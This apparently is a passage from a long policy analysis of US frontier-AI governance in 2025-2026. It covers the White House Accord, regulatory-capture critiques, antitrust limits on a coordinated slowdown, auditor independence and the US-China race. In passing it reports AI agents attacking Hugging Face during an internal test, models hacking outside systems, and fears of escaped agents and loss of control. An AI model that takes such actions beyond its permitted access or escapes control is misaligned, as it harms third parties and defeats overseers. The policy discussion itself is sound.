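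Amodei also wants to keep lawsuits, so the two men disagree about whether lawsuits are enough. They probably aren't for the worst risks, because a court acts after the harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for it. Product liability also fits poorly with the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test, not a product on sale. Hugging Face might have had to argue negligence instead. Constantin points out that the European Union has chosen liability too, with strict rules that start on 9 December 2026. But those rules add to the EU's AI Act rather than replace it.

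Most American liability law is state law, so Sacks is relying on state courts to discipline developers while the administration has been trying to stop state legislatures from regulating them.

### The record since January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry, to make developers tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told agencies to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

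Biden's order did not let the government block a model, but it entitled the government to information that it has since had to request. The reporting duty was becoming outdated, because it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. But the order let the Commerce Department change the threshold, so the administration could have kept the duty and updated it.

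In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Kratsios later said Vance wanted to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity". The United States then declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries supported, including China. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, so refusing to sign did not necessarily mean hostility to safety rules.

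In May the administration cancelled Biden's "diffusion framework", a set of export controls that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. Kratsios told his hosts in New Delhi that it had put India in a supposed second tier. Cancelling it fit the administration's aim of selling American AI to as many countries as possible.

Congress was less cooperative. House Republicans had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Three weeks later the administration published its AI Action Plan. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes the plan as a strategy for maintaining American dominance that treats winning the AI race as a matter of national security. Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs in technologies such as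 AI could "reshape the global balance of power".

The plan took some risks seriously, telling federal agencies to test frontier models for national security dangers and to fund research into understanding and controlling AI. But AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to private companies. Developers could therefore ignore the plan's safety advice without breaking any rule.

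In December 2025 Trump tried to do by executive order part of what the Senate had refused. The order aimed at preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would replace state rules, except in areas such as child safety and the states' own purchases of AI.

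Only Congress or the courts can override a state law, so the order threatened laws such as California's disclosure law but left them in force. Trump justified the order by saying that 50 sets of rules would be hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups. That is a serious argument for a single national standard, but it would be more persuasive if the administration had a standard for frontier models ready to replace the states' rules. In New Delhi, two months after the order, Kratsios said a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property, and safeguard workers, families and communities. His list did not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

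The order is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI governance must be local. Californians have particular needs too, and their legislature is closer to them than Washington is. In practice, the administration seems to use "local" to mean national, since it opposes international rules for the United States and also wants to prevent state rules.

The administration's withdrawals from international organisations extended well beyond AI. In 2025 Trump ordered the country out of the World Health Organization and ended its participation in the UN Human Rights Council, as The Republic's *The Latest* recounts. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, about half of them linked to the UN. None of them regulated frontier AI, since no international body does. But one, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, helps governments improve their computer security, and other countries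 needed this help more after the attacks that summer.

By September 2026 AI companies themselves were asking for rules. TechRadar reported Vance's description of them in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the administration and its allies were isolated in wanting faster development without ground rules from governments, and that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took a different view. That seems right about national rules, but the administration was less isolated on international ones, since Russia also wanted each state to set its own controls and China had not signed the appeal for binding safety measures.

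The administration has not left companies alone, as its treatment of Anthropic shows, but it has avoided general rules. Such rules would set out in advance what every developer must do, and would also limit what officials can do to a company they dislike. Without them, the government can still punish developers even though it rarely tells them what safety requires.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

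Trump's main response to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with a second page for signatures, which he published on 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) instead gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and here it does not mean AI beyond human ability. The day he published the accord, he also ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

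Trump signed with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Brockman of OpenAI. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day. The list covers the main American frontier developers. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Huang had called Amodei's fears overblown. Microsoft did not sign, though it trains its own large models and had once asked for a licensing regulator.

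The Accord begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Amodei had asked for outside testers and a government that could block a model, but the Accord leaves each company to judge its own safety. Its "four layers of controls and audits" are ways of helping the company judge well.

The first layer is internal controls. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord, under which companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this phrase with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had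 disclosed.

This is the best part of the document. It covers training as well as deployment, so a company could not excuse an attack by pointing out that the model was unreleased. However, it requires companies to watch for dangerous abilities but does not specify how much ability is too much or what to do when they find some. The list of areas also omits automated AI research, one of Amodei's four dangers.

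For the second layer, each company must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The team's effectiveness depends on what it can do when managers disagree with it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published during Altman's speech that day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who foresaw the problem but lacked the power to stop it, and the Accord does not clearly give them that power.

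The Accord puts outside scrutiny third. Each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, and it also chooses the auditor. An auditor could therefore give a clean report on weak controls that worked as designed. Google's proposal for annual audits has the same flaw. Unlike the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants, an auditor under the Accord could visit once a year and send a confidential report to the company's directors.

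The reports go to the fourth layer, an independent board committee that oversees the internal teams and outside assessors and must ensure that the company fixes whatever they find. Directors can be useful because they can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a warning. But they are usually independent of managers, not of shareholders, who want a return on their investment. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that stood up to him.

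The Accord lets each of these committees decide how serious a problem is, how quickly the company must fix it and whether a release should wait. Neither the government nor the public receives the reports. In a crisis like the one in July, national security officials might learn about a failed control only if the company chose to tell them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices as models improve. Most of them already did so through the Frontier Model Forum, a body for sharing safety practices that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Meta joined the next year. The clause therefore adds little. It also weakens Kratsios's warning that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents, because the administration has asked six of the largest companies in AI to write the standards themselves.

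Near the end, the signatories write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they will carry out the steps whether or not a law requires it. The suggestion is tentative, and it covers only "these steps". A law that copied the Accord would require controls, audits and committees, but it would not create a power to block a model or limit the pace of development. The signatories also name no event that would show it was time for a law, and it is hard to say what would if the attack on Hugging Face did not.

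The Accord has no deadline, no regulator and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It may still have a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers. The commission might be able to sue a company that publicly promised audits and never held any, but deception would be difficult to prove when the promise has no date.

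Biden had also started with voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made safety pledges at the White House, and three months later his executive order made some reporting compulsory. Binding rules can therefore follow a voluntary pledge quickly when a president wants them to. Trump revoked the order and, going into the Accord, told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

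### What signing did to the call for binding rules

The signatories immediately disagreed about what they had agreed to. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu took him to mean that the job was done. Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

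The Accord's text fits Sacks's reading better. It puts responsibility on the companies now and mentions law only as something that might make sense later. It includes a weak version of the first step in Amodei's September plan, outside assessment, but nothing on the other two, common limits and agreements with other countries. Zuckerberg also signed it, although he opposes any review that could delay a release.

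Refusing to sign would have made Amodei's objection clear and kept the administration from presenting the most prominent advocate of a slowdown as a partner in self-regulation. It would also have been risky, because Trump had just threatened his company, which was about to sell shares to the public. A company would have had good reasons to sign whether it wanted a law or wanted to avoid one, so the signatures are poor evidence of what any of the six wants.

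Signing did achieve something with the more reluctant companies. Meta has now promised an outside audit, which Zuckerberg's policy proposal does not mention. Employees, journalists and state officials can ask Meta and xAI who their auditor is and whether the board committee has met. If either company has no answer, that would be a strong argument for making the audits compulsory.

The Accord mainly weakened the campaign for a federal law. Before 29 September the administration had little to show in response to the summer's attacks. Afterwards it could cite the Accord and its six signatures, and members of Congress who preferred to wait could point out that Amodei had signed as well as Zuckerberg. The Accord also made it easier for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to go ahead with their Standards Authority without the federal oversight they had first wanted.

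Developers kept calling for governance after the Accord. Amodei published his outline for legislation in November, which suggests he did not think the Accord was sufficient. But he now has to persuade Congress that the Accord, a promise he signed himself, is not enough.

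## The objection that the developers are writing rules for their own benefit

Amodei also has to persuade Congress that a stricter law would protect the public more than it protects Anthropic. His critics accuse him and other developers of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape its regulation for their own benefit.

### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the modern theory behind this objection in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Companies seek regulation because a government can give them what they can't get on their own, such as subsidies, protection from new competitors and fixed prices. A favour worth a great deal to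 a few companies may cost each consumer only a few dollars, so the companies lobby for it and most consumers never notice. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, and found stricter limits where trucks competed more closely with the railways.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while publicly citing only the moral argument.

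Yandle's theory does not require anyone to lie. An AI company can fill both roles itself if its researchers are frightened of what its agents might do and its finance department expects to gain from the rules. So proof that Amodei is sincere would not settle whether the rules he supports favour Anthropic.

### Critics who agree on little else

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Cohere published Gomez's essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and worries that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. But he thinks a few dominant companies are using fear to loosen competition law so that they can set everyone's safety standards and decide how fast the technology advances. He calls them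 "a cartel by any other name". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also called the policy they want "cartel-like", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

Gomez competes with the companies he accuses. In June he warned that renting AI from foreign providers was a national security risk (Nolan, 2026). That warning is useful to Cohere, his Canadian company, whose main rivals are American. Cohere is also a substantial business, which Nolan valued, together with the German developer Aleph Alpha, at about $20 billion. Gomez has also favoured rules that would suit his business. He told Axios (2023) that companies selling AI to other businesses needed different rules from companies selling to consumers.

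David Sacks, the Trump adviser, is more worried about start-ups. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting small companies. Every developer needs lawyers, testers and security staff to comply with a safety law, and a large one can spread their cost over far more customers. Sacks is a venture capitalist who makes money when start-ups do well, and he speaks for an administration that opposes general rules anyway.

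In August 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accused the AI industry of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking rules, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that a policy built around audits could entrench the industry and distract from deeper reforms. Neither group sells AI, but both campaign for tighter control of big technology companies and need donors who share that aim, which gives them reasons to assume the worst of a company's motives.

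PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports a milder version of this charge. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press they thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

Sacks thinks the developers want too much regulation, while Public Citizen thinks they have prevented regulation. Events so far fit Public Citizen's account better. Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", as Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. If the industry has captured the government, it has gained the freedom to regulate itself, which the White House Accord gave to all six signatories. But the administration may have wanted self-regulation anyway.

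The critics also confuse two ways of profiting from a safety rule. If the leading developers agreed to slow down, each would save money on improving its models, and customers would wait longer for better ones. Companies outside the agreement would gain, as oil producers outside OPEC do when its members cut production. An expensive compliance rule would instead hurt the smaller companies. A slowdown at the frontier would give Cohere time to catch up, so Gomez, who talks about a cartel, has more to fear from standards that his rivals write and his products must meet.

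A lasting cartel also looks unlikely. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg does not want to join one and that technology executives are fiercely competitive. But customers might still lose months of improvements before a cartel collapsed.

### Credit ratings and car dealers

Gomez supports his argument with two historical cases. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It recognised three rating firms and, as Gomez recounts, never published criteria for how others could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised firms, and they later gave their top grade to securities backed by risky mortgages. The collapse of those securities helped cause the financial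 crisis of 2008.

Gomez leaves out that the regulator recognised four more firms in the intervening years, all of which disappeared through mergers. Congress ordered a proper application process in 2006, and more firms joined the list, but this was not enough to create real competition, and the original three still dominate the market.

Amodei would let private organisations test models with the government's authorisation. If the law did not say how newcomers could qualify, METR and a few others could become as hard to displace as the rating firms. Assessors also have reasons to please the companies they assess. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI assessors. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers, so someone could comply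 while hoping for a job at the company under review. The standard also can't remove an assessor's fear of losing access to future models.

The case fits the developers' other proposals less well. The rating firms never agreed to limit what they sold, so their history is weak evidence about pacing. They also failed by being too lenient, whereas Sacks complains that safety rules would be too demanding. Investors eventually found out which bonds defaulted, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI model was safe, so a lenient AI assessor might escape notice for longer.

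Gomez's other case is the exemption from competition rules that the European Commission gave car makers in 1985. The car makers had argued that they needed control over who sold and serviced their cars because cars were complex, safety-critical machines. The exemption let a maker choose its dealers, give them exclusive territories and stop them from selling to independent resellers. The Commission renewed it in 1995, then tightened it in 2002 after finding that drivers had not received the promised benefits.

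A ban on selling new cars to independent resellers did nothing for safety, even though brake repairs do require skill. AI developers could stretch a safety exemption in the same way. They have an obvious safety reason to warn one another about an escaped agent, but a much weaker one to agree on when to release their next chatbots.

But the car makers' contracts were with their own dealers, and pacing would be an agreement between rivals, which competition law treats more severely. A closer comparison is the US Justice Department's 1969 case against the big American car makers. It accused them of using a joint research programme as cover for an agreement, dating from the 1950s, to delay devices that would reduce pollution. The car makers settled without admitting guilt. The AI developers say they want to slow capabilities so that safety can catch up, whereas the car makers allegedly slowed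 the pollution devices. Regulators would need to inspect any joint AI programme to tell whether it was slowing capabilities or safety.

### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

Numbers make Sacks's objection easier to judge. Suppose a law costs every developer $50 million a year in testing, security and legal work, an invented figure that is probably far more than any current American AI law costs. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, would spend about 0.07 per cent of it on compliance. A developer with revenue of $100 million a year would spend half of it and might have to close or sell itself to a larger rival.

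A size threshold changes this result. California's SB 53, the disclosure law that Anthropic backed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said at the time that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption and had supported it to protect start-ups. The table applies the same threshold to the invented law.

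| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 0% |
| $499 million | 10% | 0% |
| $501 million | 10% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $68 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The threshold answers Sacks's complaint as it applies to start-ups. But a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would pay $50 million more. Lawmakers could avoid this jump by funding the tests from a levy on revenue. At 0.1 per cent, the company with $501 million would pay about $500,000, and the one with $68 billion would pay $68 million.

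A revenue threshold can also leave out a dangerous developer, since a laboratory with rich investors and no products could still train a powerful model. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations to report serious safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The law is therefore a little broader than Amodei implied when he said it applied only to the very largest companies.

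An article in Lawfare notes that Amodei has long argued that lawmakers should exempt small companies that are not at the frontier, so it is hard to believe that he wants rules in order to crush start-ups. Compliance costs would not protect Anthropic from its main competitors either, because OpenAI, Google and Meta can all afford them. Medium-sized developers have the most reason to worry, because they are too large to be exempt and the costs would be significant for them.

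### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes an agreement to slow down risky even if everyone involved is sincere. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Courts condemn a few kinds "per se", whatever the justification. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause in developing and releasing models looks very much like such an agreement.

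Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk depends on the design. In their scheme, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. The developers resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a company that stops may lose its place to one that doesn't. A formal contract between the companies would be more effective but would carry the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff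 prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in the deal. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

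On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, which the complaint calls SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they would not need to if the court applied the per se rule.

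The plaintiffs claim to represent paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They will find it harder to show that the companies slowed down, and the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released soon after calling for pacing may now help those two companies in court.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies want to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request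 a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt only the sharing of information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). American law already has a similar exemption for cybersecurity, which an article in Lawfare suggests as a model. This kind of exemption would be hard to use as cover for a cartel, because sharing a warning about a threat doesn't keep any product off the market.

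When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, consulted competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a general exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries had often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and warnings, but much less likely to be true of a joint limit on progress.

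Article 101 of the EU treaty contains a similar ban but allows exemptions, which *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) applies to cooperation on AI safety. An agreement can qualify if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. Developers could argue that safer AI is technical progress, but that would be an odd defence of an agreement to temporarily reduce AI development.

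A statute would be better than an exemption. Felstead points out that developers could hardly be conspiring if they were obeying a law that required them to stop at certain capability thresholds. Lawmakers would also decide when companies had to slow down and by how much, while an exemption would leave both decisions to the companies. In September Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a suspicious competitor would expect him to want. His November outline emphasizes legislation much more. Ferguson finds it suspicious that companies want both regulation and an exemption, but his administration's refusal to write limits leaves them few other ways to slow down together.

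### Choosing the assessor by lot

Assigning auditors at random is the developers' best answer to the rating-agency problem, and there is good evidence for it from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, an Indian state where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

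The researchers introduced all of these changes together, so the results can't all be attributed to random assignment. A law that adopted random assignment but let developers set the fee might achieve much less. Repeat measurements also offer an answer to the question "Who audits the AI auditors?", which Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. Desai has an interest in the answer, since her firm sells accredited AI audits.

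Legislators have considered the idea for credit ratings too. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating firms to complex securities, but Congress reduced the plan to a study and the regulator never adopted it. AI would pose a further difficulty, because a lottery among three or four qualified assessors would soon send the same people back to the same company. Random assignment also would not stop assessors from taking jobs at companies they had assessed, though a law could require them to wait a year or two first.

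Even an independent assessor needs a good test. Abdu and Jacobs observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that make AI also play a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations that governments may use to regulate it. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure of progress, and Anthropic has proposed three more. These may be good measures, but a government that can't design its own would struggle to notice if they favoured the companies that proposed them.

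### When a self-serving rule is worth having

Some rules benefit a company and the public at once. In Yandle's story, the Baptists could be right about drinking even though the bootleggers profited. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them. It was developing substitutes and expected to sell them. Governments would have been foolish to reject the limits for that reason. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

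Governments can also accept a company's proposal and change who controls it. In June 2026, AI executives offered G7 leaders a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the standards were enforceable. The companies would still contribute what they know about their models, but they could no longer write the standards alone or ignore them.

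By this test, the Standards Authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are building without government oversight deserves the most suspicion, along with any broad exemption for pacing. Both would let the developers change the rules when it suited them. The capture charge is much weaker against a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic would be among the first companies subject to it, and the officials using it might work for a president who has already threatened to prosecute the industry.

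## The objection that American developers serve American power

A law could treat every American company alike and still be meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Critics who suspect that the developers' proposals have this purpose can cite the companies' public statements. Anthropic and OpenAI have said for years that they want democracies to lead in AI, and neither claims to be neutral between states. Anthropic's plan for a slowdown depends on that lead.

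### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. This coalition would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting the same equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its strongest adversaries found it better to stop competing. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed. Corr (2025), who supported the plan in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, expected AI to break through censorship and educate people in autocracies until they brought about democratic reforms themselves. China's leaders would presumably see this as a plan to remove them.

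By June 2026 Amodei had proposed terms of membership for the coalition. He wanted members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another against hostile AI and make it "less and less attractive to be outside". Less democratic countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join. He said a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

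The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, and Anthropic has pressed for tighter controls. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks policymakers to stop chip smuggling and to close a gap in the law, which covers selling chips to Chinese companies but not renting them the same chips in a foreign data centre. It also asks for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. Anthropic thinks that with these measures the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. In May 2026 it put the lead at several months or more.

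The lead matters so much because it limits how long any slowdown can last. Amodei wrote in September that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pass them. Although Amodei said his three steps could come in any order, this limit makes coordination among democracies the main plan and agreement with China a way to extend it. With an eight-month lead and no agreement, democracies could slow down by eight months. The extra year or two he wants for alignment research is about as long as the lead Anthropic wants by 2028.

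A sincere safety advocate who accepted Amodei's premises would support export controls, but so would an executive who merely wanted weaker foreign competitors. Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a national security threat, though it can easily be both.

### The race as a lobbying argument

OpenAI also uses its version of the idea to sell its services. In July 2024 Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the only options were a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one. In May 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. OpenAI said it would coordinate this work with the US government and described the product as "democratic AI". Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies whose people cannot vote out their rulers. OpenAI could answer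 that the principles behind a model matter more than the customer's form of government, but then a buyer would learn little from the word "democratic" except that the model isn't Chinese.

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. When Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a suggested answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but in 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI told the White House that year that the race was "effectively over"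 if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and Americans couldn't. On the day Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, it said that democracies should lead in AI.

In most of these cases, a company used the race with China to ask for fewer limits on itself. Amodei used it to argue for export controls instead. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the argument that American AI laws would let China jump ahead was "absolutely correct", but he wanted to find a way to have both the laws and the lead.

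However, a politician can accept the goal of winning the AI race without accepting the developers' other proposals. The Trump administration made winning a national goal but refused binding rules for frontier models. It did not fully adopt the export controls either. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. When Amodei asked for a slowdown, opponents used his own warnings against him. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article in the British magazine UnHerd.

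Leavy's charge is weak against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. Tests that delayed each release by a few weeks would reduce that lead only slightly. A slowdown of a year or more could erase it, so the charge is much stronger against what Amodei now wants.

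### Why a lead doesn't make AI safe

Critics of the race are most convincing when they separate the claim that AI should be safe from the claim that the United States and its allies should have the best AI. The developers tend to make the two claims together. A model that escapes human control is just as dangerous if an American company built it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

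Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics. He thinks nobody knows how to control AI that surpasses people, so the country that wins the race would gain a system it couldn't control. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds the same difficulty in Amodei's September essay, in which Amodei fears that AI will escape control when he discusses safety but assumes it will obey whichever government owns it when he discusses China.

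Amodei answers that Chinese projects would run the risks his own company is trying to prevent or, if they avoided those risks, would dominate democracies militarily. This assumes that American companies are preventing the risks, which the incidents of 2026 make hard to accept. If a country uses part of its lead to slow down for safety, it can no longer use that part for military power or to influence the rules. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. If only democracies slow down, that can be true only if something else, such as tighter export controls, slows China by as much.

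Bauschard also asks what the United States would be leading in, since it could have the best model while China had AI in more factories, vehicles and drones. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related point in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic expects armies to field new AI abilities within weeks, but Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies that spread through whole economies and found that each took far longer. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He adds that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, so China might not make better use of an equally good model.

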